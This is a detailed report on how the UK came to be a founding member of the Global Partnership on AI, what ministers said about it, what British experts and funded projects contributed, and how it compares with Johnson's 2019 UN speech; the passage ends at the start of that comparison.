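# The UK as a founding member of the Global Partnership on AI under Boris Johnson

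## How the Global Partnership on AI was founded

The United Kingdom was one of the fifteen founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an international body in which governments and outside experts run projects on the responsible use of AI. GPAI launched on 15 June 2020, when Boris Johnson had been prime minister for almost eleven months. Johnson had called for common principles on new technology at the United Nations in September 2019, which raises the question of whether his speech was connected to the UK's membership.

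The idea for the partnership came from Canada and France more than a year before Johnson took office in July 2019.

### The Canadian and French proposal

The Global Partnership on AI grew out of the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US), whose meetings the EU also attends. The group's leaders first discussed AI at Taormina, Italy, in 2017, according to the University of Toronto's *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Final Compliance Report* (Byrd, 2020), which assesses how well G7 members keep their summit promises. Canada held the presidency in 2018, when the leaders met at Charlevoix, Quebec. Shortly before that summit, on 7 June, the *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (Government of Canada, 2018) called for an "international study group" on AI. The group would bring together government experts, scientists, business people and members of civil society, supported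 by a small permanent staff. They would work independently, gather existing research on AI and its social and economic effects, and try to anticipate its consequences. A task force had until the end of the year to propose how to set the group up.

By December 2018 the study group had become the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, and the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau, announced its mandate at a G7 conference on AI. It was modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science for governments (Simonite 2020, *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI*, WIRED). Under the mandate, published by Trudeau's office, members could ask the panel for reports and assessments. The panel would also follow work on AI at the OECD, the G20 and the UN and look for gaps. Its possible themes included data privacy, the future of work, and "governance,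 laws and justice". The panel had no power to make rules, but its analysis was meant to guide AI policy.

The first record of the UK's interest dates from May 2019, when Theresa May was still prime minister. The G7's digital ministers met in Paris on 15 May, with Australia, Chile, India and New Zealand as guests, and discussed the panel. The G7's *Chair's Summary* lists those who had expressed interest in it: Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, India and the European Union. The US took part in the meeting but is not on the list. An expression of interest commits a government to very little, and the summary has no detail on who spoke for the UK or what they wanted from the panel. Even so, the UK had shown interest in the project at least two months before Johnson became prime minister and four months before the UN speech.

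Canada and France planned to launch the panel at the G7 summit in Biarritz in August 2019, according to the Government of Canada's press release of 16 May that year, *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use*. They had also drafted a declaration for participants to sign, which set out ten shared values, including human rights, openness, accountability and the protection of democratic institutions.

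### The OECD AI Principles

Also in May 2019, governments adopted a recommendation on AI that competed with that declaration. They did so through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body whose members are mostly rich countries. The recommendation's contents are usually called the OECD AI Principles. In a press release on the day GPAI launched, the OECD (2020) said they consisted of five principles for responsible AI and five recommendations to governments, backed by more than 40 countries. Under the principles, AI should benefit people and the planet; its developers and operators should respect human rights, the rule of law and democratic values; people should be able to understand and challenge AI decisions about them; systems should be secure and safe; and someone should be accountable for how they work. The recommendations cover public spending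 on research, access to data and infrastructure, regulation that leaves room for experiment, help for workers, and international co-operation.

None of this is legally binding, which probably explains its wide appeal. In the Fortune newsletter *Data Sheet—Trump's Smart Move on Artificial Intelligence*, Pressman and Lashinsky (2019) called the principles "mostly fluffy stuff" but welcomed the Trump administration's decision to sign. The UK also signed, as the science minister Amanda Solloway confirmed in an August 2020 letter to the House of Lords, answering a question about whether the government would join any international set of principles (Solloway, 2020). She also named UNESCO, the Council of Europe and the International Telecommunication Union as places where the UK was active, but did not mention GPAI, which was then two months old.

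### Biarritz, August 2019

At Biarritz on 26 August 2019, the G7 leaders and four guests agreed the *Biarritz Strategy for an Open, Free and Secure Digital Transformation* (2019), which refers to the project by its new name, the Global Partnership on AI, but does not launch it. The leaders "acknowledge" it as an initiative of Canada and France, along with "other related initiatives", and welcome the OECD's willingness to help. The text gives the proposal minimal support, most likely because one of the seven governments did not want it.

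Johnson attended the G7 summit a month after becoming prime minister, which made him one of the leaders in whose name the strategy was issued. There is no sign that he wanted to talk about the partnership. In his closing remarks on 26 August, *PM statement at G7*, Johnson (2019) spoke of biodiversity, girls' education, Iran and Hong Kong, and mentioned technology only in passing, as a field for collaboration. Two days earlier he had met Trudeau, one of the partnership's two sponsors. The UK Government's *PM meeting with Canadian Prime Minister at G7* (2019) lists girls' education, trade and Hong Kong as the agenda. Officials write these short notes to advertise priorities, so the notes cannot rule out a conversation about AI, but they suggest that AI was not what Downing Street wanted the summit to be remembered for.

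The Toronto researchers later gave the UK full marks for keeping the promise on AI in the Biarritz text. This is limited evidence of British enthusiasm, because the promise was to "continue to explore ways" of advancing work on AI, and Byrd recorded that every other G7 member and the EU also got full marks.

### American reluctance and its reversal

By January 2020 every G7 country except the US supported the partnership. Lynne Parker, the US deputy chief technology officer, told WIRED that the group "could be too heavy-handed" and hold back AI development, and that it looked likely to repeat work the OECD was already doing. France's digital minister, Cédric O, had raised the matter in Washington the month before with Parker's superior, Michael Kratsios. O's case rested largely on China, where the authorities were using facial recognition to strengthen their control over the population. O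 argued that western countries needed common rules if they did not want that model.

The six went ahead in the meantime, and a Canadian government spokesperson told the magazine that they were meeting every two weeks with several other interested countries. British officials were presumably in these talks during Johnson's first winter in office. Warman (2021), a minister in the digital department, said in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, that the UK had "helped drive this initiative forward".

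The US reversed its position in the spring, and on 27 May 2020 Kratsios announced that it would join. Bloomberg's *U.S. Will Join G-7 AI Pact, Citing Threat From China* (2020) reported the decision. Kratsios wanted a check on China's approach to AI, which in his view had "twisted" the technology against the values of the US and its allies. He said the pandemic had made the matter urgent, pointing to reports of Chinese software that gave citizens a colour-coded health score and restricted their movements accordingly. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020), an opinion article along the same lines, presented the partnership as a chance for democracies to shape how AI developed.

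China was only part of the explanation. The group's scope had also changed over a year of negotiation, according to *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China*, the Indian newspaper Daily Excelsior's version of an interview Kratsios gave the Associated Press. Kratsios said American negotiators had taken pains to establish that the partnership would "not be a standard-setting or policy-making body". Both O and Kratsios were responding to China, but O wanted common rules, while Kratsios wanted a group of democracies that would not write any.

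The texts partly support Kratsios's account. In May 2019 the Canadian government was still describing a panel that would foster "coordination on AI policy development". The founders' statement of June 2020 replaced the policy work with research and "applied activities". It also dropped the declaration of ten values and referred instead to the OECD recommendation, which the US had already signed. "Governance, laws and justice", one of the possible themes of 2018, did not become a working group, while innovation and commercialisation did. But the panel of 2018 had no rule-making power, so some of what Kratsios claimed to have secured was there from the start. The OECD's supporting role, which addressed the complaint about duplication, also dates from 2019, before the US joined.

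### The launch

The US held the G7 presidency in 2020, and Kratsios helped lead the video meeting of science and technology ministers on 28 May. The declaration they issued that day is mostly about COVID-19 research (G7, 2020). In one paragraph, the ministers say they intend to launch the partnership, and that its first work will include pandemic response and recovery. Some press reports treated this meeting as the launch, while Byrd places the founding earlier, at Biarritz. The better date is 15 June 2020, when all the founders announced their membership together.

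They did so in GPAI's *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The fifteen were:

- the seven G7 countries: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States;
- the European Union, which was still completing its formal accession;
- seven countries from outside the G7: Australia, India, Mexico, New Zealand, the Republic of Korea, Singapore and Slovenia.

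Almost half the founders came from outside the G7, though China was not one of them. All the founders were committed to human rights and "shared democratic values", as set out in the OECD recommendation.

The founders set up four working groups of experts, on responsible AI, data governance (how organisations collect, share and control the data that AI systems need), the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. In the short term, the experts would also look into how AI could help countries respond to and recover from COVID-19.

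Three offices would support them. The OECD would house the secretariat in Paris, although the arrangements were still being finalised on launch day. Two Centres of Expertise, in Montréal and Paris, would provide research and administrative help and organise an annual meeting of all the experts, starting in Canada in December 2020. President Emmanuel Macron of France had announced this arrangement at a forum in Paris in October 2019. FCC Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*, a notice from the French chamber of commerce there, describes how the centres would divide the work. Inria, the French national institute for computer science, would run the Paris centre and look after the groups on work and on innovation, and Montréal would take the other two. Canada's federal government had promised its centre 10 million Canadian dollars over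 five years, and Quebec another 5 million. The UK would host none of the three offices, which were all in Canada and France, the two countries that had proposed the partnership.

The link with the OECD has lasted. In May 2026 the G7's digital ministers still referred to OECD support "through the Global Partnership on AI" when writing about a scheme for companies to report on their AI.

### What GPAI can and cannot do

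GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), a revision that ministers approved in Tokyo that November, gives the fullest account of its powers. The original 2020 terms may have differed in detail, but Kratsios's description and the reporting from January 2020 agree with the revision on the main point. Membership carries no legally binding rights or obligations. GPAI works on putting the OECD principles into practice "rather than on developing high-level AI norms or policy", and it stays out of national defence.

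GPAI can produce work such as reports, datasets and software tools, and give advice. Experts in a working group propose projects, and a Steering Committee, half government representatives and half experts, assembles the proposals into a work plan. The governments, meeting as a council, approve the plan, and the experts carry it out. The results can include practical recommendations, but they are the sole responsibility of the experts who sign them, who serve as individuals and represent no country. Ministers may issue their own recommendations based on this work. No government has to follow them, and GPAI has no authority over companies.

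Under these terms, a member state has indirect influence. It has a vote in the council, where contested decisions usually need a two-thirds majority. It can nominate up to three experts and fund projects, and it pays an equal share of the secretariat's costs. If a member acts against the shared values, the others can expel it by a two-thirds vote, the heaviest penalty available. A member can leave at any time by writing to the secretariat.

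## Why ministers said the UK joined

Ministers never set out a full case for joining GPAI, perhaps because membership committed the UK to very little. They gave their reasons in short remarks and in single sentences of longer documents, the last of them almost two years after the launch. Some of those remarks repeat the text that all fifteen founders issued in June 2020, so they are a poor guide to what the UK in particular wanted.

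The earliest British announcement gives no reason for joining. On 28 May 2020, when the G7's science ministers met by video, the UK Government's *International supercomputer pact set to fire up UK COVID-19 research* reported that the UK had committed to "launching a global partnership on artificial intelligence". This took up half a sentence in a press release mainly about the UK joining an American-led consortium that offered COVID-19 researchers time on supercomputers. Amanda Solloway, the science minister, and John Whittingdale, the minister for media and data, had represented the UK at the meeting, and their quotations in the press release were about the consortium.

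On 15 June the government published the founders' joint statement on its website. The statement contains only aims common to all the founders, who included India, Mexico and Slovenia. No comment on the launch by a British minister has been found from June, though one may exist.

### Good practice and leadership

Baroness Barran, a junior minister in the digital department, was the first minister to explain the decision, while answering questions about AI and COVID-19 in the House of Lords on 9 September 2020 (Hansard, 2020). When Lord Holmes of Richmond asked what the government hoped for from GPAI, she replied that the government saw it as a means of "spreading good practice across the world", which would help the UK innovate and learn fast.

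Barran's answer about good practice and quick learning is the nearest thing to a distinctively British reason, since the joint statement mentions neither. It also fits what GPAI could do, because its experts could write reports and build tools that any member was free to copy. The answer expresses a modest hope and does not mention rules. But Barran gave no example of a practice the UK wanted to export or a lesson it wanted to learn, and the next peer moved on to public trust.

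Barran had brought up GPAI herself a few minutes earlier. The Bishop of Oxford, a board member of the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, had asked her to affirm the importance of ethics and good governance in technology. Barran answered that the UK had "recently committed to global leadership on this issue" as a founding member of GPAI. She presented this as following on from a statement the prime minister had made the year before. The claim to leadership does not come from the joint statement, but the rest of her sentence, which describes an initiative "grounded in human rights, inclusion, diversity, innovation and economic growth", repeats it almost word for word.

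The claim to leadership was a large one for a country that was one of fifteen founders, since Canada and France had proposed the partnership and would host all its offices. The timing may help explain it. That summer the government had abandoned an algorithm for setting A-level grades, which it had turned to when the pandemic stopped the exams. Lord Browne of Ladyton reminded Barran of this, and of a Home Office system for visa applications that had favoured white applicants and that the department had scrapped ahead of a court case. It was useful for ministers to be able to point to an international commitment to ethical AI. They also routinely spoke of leadership. When Lord Stevenson of Balmacara asked whether British rules would stay aligned with the EU's, Barran said that the government wanted "to be a leader in the regulation of AI".

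The theme came up again on 14 October, when the Lords Liaison Committee took evidence on an earlier inquiry into AI. According to the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2020), Lord Clement-Jones asked Lorna Gratton, a civil servant, whether GPAI had an ethical dimension. Gratton was co-head of the Office for AI, the government unit that handled relations with GPAI. She replied, "Yes, absolutely," and went on to discuss the UK's part in drafting GPAI's founding documents. Clement-Jones then suggested that membership was one way for the government to demonstrate where it stood on ethics, and Gratton agreed. Her agreement supports Barran's account, although the suggestion was Clement-Jones's.

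Caroline Dinenage, the minister for digital and culture, said in an interview with Stephen Metcalfe, co-chair of the parliamentary group on AI, that without "an international response" to the deployment and governance of AI, the challenges would "become insurmountable". The Big Innovation Centre's *We are the biggest digital country in Europe*, an undated summary of the conversation, then mentions the UK's early support for GPAI. It is unclear whether Dinenage or the writer of the summary made that connection.

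### Putting the OECD AI Principles into effect

DCMS, then the digital department, gave a more practical reason on 19 May 2021 in its *Government Response to the Committee on Standards in Public Life's 2020 Report*. The committee, which advises the prime minister on ethical standards in public life, had complained that public bodies faced three sets of principles for AI and could not tell which to follow: the OECD's, the government's own Data Ethics Framework and the FAST SUM Principles.

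The department replied that each set had its own history and purpose. It classed the OECD AI Principles as international norms and wrote that the UK was "committed to implementing these through its involvement as a founding member" of GPAI. Matt Warman, the minister for digital infrastructure, signed the covering letter.

Any of the founders could have written that sentence, because the joint statement ties GPAI to the OECD recommendation. The department's use of it was particular to the UK, since it was replying to a domestic question about which principles British officials should follow. It is a weak answer to that question, because GPAI's experts had no authority over British hospitals or ministries. The measures in the response that would affect officials are domestic ones, such as the Data Ethics Framework and the guidelines on buying AI systems that the government had published in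 June 2020.

The department relied more on another international commitment than on GPAI. When discussing the legal basis for using AI in public services, it quoted at length from a statement on AI and human rights by the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights on the internet. Under that statement, states should assess the effects of AI systems on human rights before deploying them and offer a remedy to people whose rights they violate. The response's one sentence on GPAI was written eleven months after the launch, so it is better evidence of how the department later justified membership than of why the UK had joined.

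### Democratic values and the agreement with Washington

Michael Kratsios, the US chief technology officer, had defended American membership of GPAI as a check on China. British ministers did not use this argument when they spoke about the partnership, but on 25 September 2020 the digital secretary, Oliver Dowden, and the business secretary, Alok Sharma, signed an agreement with Kratsios on AI research that included a similar argument.

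Most of the UK Government's *Declaration of the United States of America and the United Kingdom* (2020) concerns science policy. The two governments planned to review their existing research links, recommend priorities, co-ordinate programmes, and encourage researchers and students to work together. They also wanted to share information about regulation, partly to remove barriers to innovation. Two passages are political. The opening clause lists "the protection of democratic values" among the reasons AI matters, along with economic growth, health and national security. The last of the four aims includes protecting against attempts to use AI "in the service of authoritarianism and repression". That wording is much blunter than the "shared democratic values" of the GPAI statement, which fifteen governments had to agree on.

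The declaration refers to "multilateral cooperation frameworks" but does not name GPAI, which was then three months old. Global Government Forum's *US-UK AI cooperation deal lands in a crowded landscape* quoted Liesje Schreinemacher, a liberal member of the European Parliament, who contrasted the common project with two countries that "want to work together in a bilateral way, as well". GPAI's purpose did not rule out bilateral deals, and it had little to do with student exchanges or joint research programmes. Still, the UK and US, both founding members, had opened a separate channel before GPAI's experts held their first annual meeting.

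Opposition to authoritarian uses of AI was British policy by the autumn of 2020, but it may not have been why the UK joined GPAI. The UK had shown interest in the project a year before Kratsios presented it as an answer to China, and the ministers who later explained the UK's membership gave other reasons.

### National advantage and shared problems

The UK Government's *National AI Strategy*, published in September 2021, mentions GPAI in two chapters, for different purposes. The chapter on governance lists it with the OECD, the Council of Europe and UNESCO, as part of an effort to ensure that human rights, democratic principles and the rule of law shaped the rules for AI. The government said that the UK had "helped found" GPAI and was funding research there to provide evidence for this wider work. In the next paragraph, it promised to act against uses of AI "in the service of authoritarianism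 and repression", a phrase taken from the American declaration.

In the strategy's chapter on spreading AI through the economy, the government wrote that it would use both GPAI and the agreement with the US to pursue new technology in the energy sector, "to maximise our strategic advantage". The founders' statement includes economic growth among its aims, but does not mention one member getting ahead of the others. The strategy names no energy project, and the government may have included the sentence to fit GPAI into a document about competitiveness. Even so, it shows that the government did not value the partnership for ethics alone.

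The fullest ministerial statement came later still, in a speech by Chris Philp, the minister for technology and the digital economy, at AI UK, a conference in London. The speech was published on 23 March 2022 as *International collaboration on AI and data governance*. Philp said the UK was "proud" to be a founding member and that its membership reflected a "longstanding commitment to bring key partners around the table". He mainly argued that the working groups brought together experts from many countries on problems that crossed borders. He gave the example of a report on AI and climate change that researchers in the UK, Germany and Canada had written and colleagues in France, Sweden and the US had overseen. Philp also argued that research on the effects of AI had concentrated for too long on rich countries, and he praised a GPAI project with partners in Africa, Asia, Oceania and Latin America.

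Philp was there to welcome two pieces of GPAI research that the UK had funded, so he could be expected to praise the partnership. He spoke a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and began with the importance of digital connections to "our democratic freedoms". Even so, he presented GPAI as a way of doing research together, not as an alliance against authoritarian states.

### How much GPAI mattered to ministers

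However, ministers did not mention GPAI on several occasions when they might have. At the October 2020 hearing, Lord St John of Bletso asked about the UK's place in the world. Dinenage talked about investment, visas and the number of British technology companies worth more than a billion dollars, and Solloway talked about start-ups and research talent. Neither minister mentioned GPAI at any point in the session. Solloway had already left the partnership out of her August letter to the Lords.

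The Liaison Committee was more interested, and in its report that December it welcomed the development of GPAI "and the UK's role as a founder member". Dinenage and Solloway signed the UK Government's reply, *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), published on 22 February. In it, the ministers reprinted the committee's paragraph but added nothing of their own about GPAI. They then discussed a fast-track visa for scientists, access to the EU's Horizon Europe research programme, the declaration with the US, and fellowships for AI researchers.

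The committee's comments partly explain the omission. It had praised the government and asked for nothing on GPAI, while its next paragraph warned that the UK must not become less welcoming to researchers, a concern that visas and fellowships address. But ministers did mention the American declaration in the same passage. Elsewhere in the response, the government noted that the UK was a founder member of another body, the US-led AI Partnership for Defence. It evidently thought some international memberships worth mentioning to the committee unprompted.

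A month later, the UK Government published *Global Britain in a competitive age*, its review of security, defence, development and foreign policy, usually known as the Integrated Review. Its passages on AI, scientific partnerships and rules for new technology mention Horizon Europe, the European research network Eureka and the Freedom Online Coalition, but not GPAI. One likely reason is that the review focuses on influence over "rules, norms and standards", which GPAI had agreed to leave to others. To gain that influence, the government preferred the bodies that write technical standards, and it announced its own conference, the Future Tech Forum, to discuss principles for technology.

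The ministers' rank is another indication. Barran, Warman and Philp, who made the case for GPAI in Parliament, in print and at an event, were all ministers of the most junior rank, while two cabinet ministers signed the declaration with the US.

Johnson's government took the UK into GPAI, and he wrote the foreword to the Integrated Review, but no remark of his own about the partnership has turned up. He may have made one, particularly in private talks with Justin Trudeau or Emmanuel Macron, whose governments had proposed the partnership. The recorded reasons for joining come from his ministers and their departments.

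## What the UK and British experts did in the partnership

Ministers and officials represented the UK in GPAI, while British academics and business people joined its working groups. The government nominated experts and sometimes presented their work as a British contribution, although under GPAI's rules they represented only themselves.

### Choosing the experts

In GPAI's first years, an expert needed a nomination from a member or a recommendation from UNESCO. GPAI's guidance page, *Expert participation*, describes the role as six to eight hours of unpaid work a month for a renewable term of one or two years. Experts paid for their own travel unless their government or employer helped. By 2022 people could also put themselves forward. The terms of reference that GPAI adopted that November set the term at three years.

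An expert's workplace did not always show which member had sent them. Carl Benedikt Frey directed research on the future of work at Oxford, but he sat in the partnership's working group on that subject for the European Union.

Governments also had a say in who led the groups. In the summer of 2020 Jeni Tennison wrote in *An introduction to the Global Partnership on AI's work on data governance* that the UK government had asked her to co-chair the data governance group. She was then vice president of the Open Data Institute, a British organisation that promotes the trustworthy use of data. Bengio and Chatila wrote in *An introduction to the Global Partnership on AI's work on Responsible AI* that Canada and France had issued similar invitations. The four working groups had eight co-chairs in 2020: two worked in Canada, two in France, and one each in the UK, Germany, Japan and Slovenia.

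### What the government did

Lorna Gratton, co-head of the Office for AI, told the House of Lords Liaison Committee on 14 October 2020 that the UK had "helped to develop the references and memorandum of understanding" for GPAI. "References" probably meant the terms of reference. The claim is plausible, given the regular talks before the launch, but Gratton did not say which provisions British officials wrote or argued for. She also called the UK "a very active participant", when the working groups had been meeting for only a few months.

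In April 2021 the Labour MP Darren Jones asked the government what the UK was contributing. In a reply republished on the website Parallel Parliament, Matt Warman, the digital infrastructure minister, wrote that "UK representatives" had given the working groups their "valuable inputs and expertise", and that several experts sat on the Steering Committee. He named only Joanna Shields, the committee's co-chair. The rest of his answer was about GPAI in general, including its first summit and the admission of Brazil, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain.

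Warman did not mention money, a project the UK had started or anything an official had done. Some of the "representatives" may have been civil servants, but his one example was an expert who, under GPAI's rules, did not represent the UK.

The government later funded research. According to GPAI's *Data Governance Working Group Report* (2022), the centre in Montréal first funded the group's projects, and the group then got more money from the UK's Office for AI and a Singaporean government agency. The British money went to two projects, on data justice and data trusts. The report does not give the amount.

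### Joanna Shields

Baroness Shields held the most senior position of any British expert. She was chief executive of BenevolentAI, which uses AI to look for new medicines, and had earlier been the UK's minister for internet safety and security. GPAI's short profile, *Baroness Joanna Shields*, describes her as the "UK nominated expert" on using AI against COVID-19. In November 2020 she was elected chair of the experts' plenary, the annual meeting of all the working groups, and co-chair of the Steering Committee, according to her *About Joanna*.

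The two posts probably went together. Under the 2022 terms of reference, the chair of the experts also co-chairs the Steering Committee with the chair of the governments' council. The committee draws up the work plan and assigns experts to working groups, so its co-chairs have real influence over what GPAI studies.

Joanna Shields writes on her website that as co-chair from 2020 to 2022 she "led efforts to unite the world's leading experts", companies and governments behind responsible AI. The UK government had nominated her to GPAI, but she held the post as an individual and did not speak for ministers.

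### British members of the working groups

Eleven people based in the UK, including Frey, belonged to the working groups or to the subgroup on the pandemic in 2020. All but one of the membership lists give each expert's country. GPAI's *Responsible Development, Use and Governance of AI Working Group Report* (2020) counts three members in the UK without identifying them, so the names given below for that group are inferred from their employers.

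| Group | Members based in the UK, 2020 |
|---|---|
| Responsible AI | Pushmeet Kohli (DeepMind), Marta Kwiatkowska (Oxford University), Roger Taylor (Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation) |
| Data governance | Jeni Tennison (Open Data Institute), co-chair; Neil Lawrence (Cambridge University) |
| Future of work | Mark Graham (Oxford Internet Institute); Anne-Marie Imafidon (Stemettes); Carl Benedikt Frey (Oxford University), listed under the European Union |
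| Innovation and commercialisation | Tabitha Goldstaub (CognitionX) |
| Pandemic response subgroup | Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk), Joanna Shields (BenevolentAI) |

Two of the eleven had close links with the government. Taylor came from its advisory body on data ethics, and Goldstaub chaired the AI Council, an independent committee that advised ministers. GPAI expected both to act independently in its working groups, but the government already had access to their views at home.

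According to GPAI's *Future of Work Working Group Report* (2020), Graham and Imafidon led a small team on working conditions, whose task was to find out how employers could keep jobs decent as they brought in more AI. Imafidon also joined the team on bias and the team on examples of AI in the workplace, which had made an initial survey of 53 cases by November 2020.

Goldstaub's group studied how to move AI from the laboratory into use. GPAI's *Innovation & Commercialization Working Groupe Report* (2020) describes fourteen schemes to help the private sector do this, in Germany, Japan, France, India, Singapore and the Nordic countries. None was British, though Baroness Barran had told the Lords two months earlier that the government saw GPAI as a way to spread good practice.

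The pandemic subgroup had 22 experts from 14 countries. It set out to catalogue the AI tools in use against COVID-19, assess the promising ones and recommend further projects (*An introduction to the Global Partnership on AI's Pandemic Response*). Ó hÉigeartaigh sat on its steering committee and chaired a discussion at the Montréal summit in December 2020, according to *GPAI AI and Pandemic Response report and video* (2020), a notice from his research centre, CSER.

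### Data justice

The data justice project is a good example of how the government, GPAI and a British institution worked together. It began with a criticism of the usual approach to data governance, which focuses on individual privacy and legal compliance. An AI system can meet both requirements and still harm a whole community, for instance because the data leave that community out. The working group therefore asked how groups of people could be fairly represented in the data used for AI and share in the benefits.

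The experts in charge were Alison Gillwald, from a South African research organisation, and Dewey Murdick, from an American one. The British role was to do much of the research and pay for part of it. GPAI chose the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, to lead the work in 2021. The institute's *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* (2021) was an interim report for the Paris summit that November.

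*Advancing data justice research and practice* (Leslie, Katell and colleagues, 2022), commissioned by the Montréal centre, reviewed the existing literature for the project. The UK government's Office for AI funded an expansion of the project. According to the paper's notes, grants from two UK research councils, which distribute government money for science, also supported the research.

The extra government funding made a large difference, according to the institute's own account in AI Standards Hub's *Advancing data justice*. It let the institute's researchers carry out more than 120 interviews and 12 workshops. They worked with twelve partner organisations from low- and middle-income countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania, and each wrote a report on what data justice would mean where it worked. The institute also compiled case studies and wrote separate guides for policymakers,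 developers and affected communities.

Chris Philp, the technology minister, launched this material in March 2022 to an audience of 600. That autumn the working group condensed it into a ten-page policy brief and two short primers. The brief makes ten recommendations, including that communities as well as individuals should have rights over data, that competition law should stop dominant companies from hoarding data, and that platform workers should be able to take their ratings with them when they leave. Funding the research did not commit the UK to any of these recommendations.

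Most known uses of the work are by closely connected projects and researchers. GPAI reported in 2022 that the brief and primer had begun to influence two of its other projects, on biodiversity and on data about displaced people. *Primer on data and social justice* (Howson, Gillwald and Murdick, 2025) draws extensively on the institute's research. The Alan Turing Institute also teaches the subject with its own *Widening approaches to data justice research and practice*. These uses show that other researchers found the project useful, which is easier to achieve than changing how a government or company handles data.

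### Data trusts and the working group's verdict

The other project with British funding, on data trusts, had a clearer but partly negative result. In a data trust, independent trustees manage data for the people it comes from and have a legal duty to act in their interests. The British government had tried the idea before GPAI took it up. Caroline Dinenage, the digital minister, told the Liaison Committee in October 2020 that the government had run pilots and worked on a legal framework. She said that businesses had good commercial reasons not to share data with competitors, and that the Open Data Institute was now continuing the work.

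Neil Lawrence of Cambridge led GPAI's project on data trusts with experts from South Korea and Ghana. In 2021 the working group agreed a definition of a data trust and reviewed the relevant law. In 2022 it studied whether trusts could help with climate change. The Open Data Institute, Cambridge University and the Aapti Institute, an Indian research organisation, supported the research.

The team began with a long list of problems, from air quality to wildlife conservation, and looked for ones where data and AI could help and where ordinary people could have a say in how others used their data. It settled on three cases:

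- cyclists in London, who could pool data about their journeys to argue for better cycle routes;
- small farmers in India, who could get more precise advice in return for data about their land;
- people in Peru whom climate change had displaced, whose accounts a trust could look after and share with organisations they had reason to trust.

For each case, the team asked whether people had a reason to take part, whether anyone wanted the data, whether someone could lead the trust and pay for it, and whether local law and technology would let trustees control the data.

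Only the London trust was assessed favourably. In India and Peru the main obstacle was the law, because a trust can only exercise data rights that people already have. The team recommended that the working group look at simpler community-run arrangements, without trustees who have special legal duties. The group accepted this and went on to study displaced people around Lake Chad. It also published a plan for the London trust that city authorities could adopt and invited interested parties to get in touch, which suggests that nobody had yet agreed to build it in November 2022.

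The working group was assessing its own project, so this was not an independent review. But the experts had little reason to exaggerate the difficulties, and their finding counts against an idea that the British government had paid them to develop. The finding also suggests that the model suited British conditions better than those of the poorer countries GPAI hoped to help.

The group had similar trouble turning research into practice in its third project, which Singapore supported. The project covered techniques for using data without exposing private information. The team interviewed experts and found more than 20 possible uses, but most failed the first round of checks, mainly because no particular hospital, city or company was ready to take charge of them.

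### After the merger with the OECD

GPAI stopped being a separate organisation in mid-2024, when it combined with the OECD's own work on AI. Until then, its 2022 terms of reference had required every GPAI publication to state that GPAI and the OECD were separate entities. The OECD web page *Working Group on Responsible AI* now lists the older expert reports in an archive, with a warning that those planned before the merger do not reflect the positions of GPAI's or the OECD's members. A notice on the *Innovation and commercialisation* page of GPAI's former website says that the site will no longer be updated.

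The name has survived. In December 2026 the OECD's AI website described the merged body as an "integrated partnership" under the GPAI brand, and it still had pages for the four original working-group themes. Some of the people were the same too. Catherine Régis, a member of the responsible AI group in 2020, was one of the writers of an article that appeared there on 4 December, Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026), *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*

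British ministers have less occasion to mention GPAI now that it is part of the OECD's work. In a short House of Lords debate on 23 June 2026, *Artificial Intelligence: Global Governance*, the minister began by listing where the UK was working with other countries: the series of AI summits, the G7, the United Nations and the network of national AI security institutes. When a peer asked what leadership role the UK could play, she pointed to its own AI Security Institute, whereas Barran had pointed to GPAI in September 2020.

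Later in the debate, when asked about the World Health Organization's guidance on AI in health care, the minister named the OECD as one of the "many different forums" in which the UK took part. She may have thought this covered GPAI, but neither she nor any of the peers mentioned GPAI by name. The exchange was brief and peers chose most of the topics, so ministers may well have mentioned it elsewhere.

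## Johnson's 2019 UN call compared with the partnership

Boris Johnson addressed the UN General Assembly on 24 September 2019, four weeks after the Biarritz summit and almost nine months before GPAI's launch. He said British prime ministers usually spoke there about defending "the rules of a peaceful world", but he wanted to talk about technology.

### What Johnson asked for

The government's text of the speech, *PM speech to the UN General Assembly* (Johnson, 2019), is mostly about surveillance and control. Johnson described a future in which mattresses, fridges and lamp posts recorded people's habits and sent them to "some great cloud of data". He said algorithms might decide who got a mortgage or an operation, and nobody would be able to plead with them. He also said some governments already censored private messages as people wrote them. He mentioned AI by name only briefly, alongside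 synthetic biology and nanotechnology, and asked whether each would do good or harm.

Johnson called himself "profoundly optimistic" all the same, and gave examples such as hearing implants and mobile banking in Africa. He thought the outcome would depend on the values that guided the design of new technology. The General Assembly had adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights seven decades earlier, and he feared that its promises of privacy and free expression would mean nothing if technology did not respect them. He made five requests:

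- Designers should build in "freedom, openness and pluralism" from the outset.
- The ethical judgements behind a design should be transparent to everyone.
- Countries that shared these values should speak up more in the bodies that write technical standards.
- "Above all", governments should agree common global principles to shape the norms and standards for emerging technology.
- They should come to a summit in London in 2020, where the UK would try to assemble "the broadest possible coalition" for this work.

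Johnson did not make clear who belonged in the coalition. He described the mission as one for the UK "and all who share our values", but he was speaking to the whole General Assembly, and UN News (2019) reported that he had invited the UN's member states. A summit open to all of them would have included the governments he was accusing of digital authoritarianism. He offered no draft principles and no date beyond "next year". The trade website ITPro asked the government for details and had received no answer when it published *Boris Johnson summons world leaders for tech summit* (2019).

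Johnson praised the work of the EU, the Commonwealth and the UN on technology, then said that "we must be still more ambitious". He did not mention the G7, the OECD or GPAI, although he and other leaders had acknowledged the Canadian and French project at Biarritz a month earlier. He also did not mention that the UK had already signed common AI principles through the OECD. He may have thought the principles too narrow because they covered a single technology, or his speechwriters may not have thought of them.

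### How GPAI compares

GPAI resembled Johnson's proposal in its values and in its use of outside experts, but it was a much narrower project.

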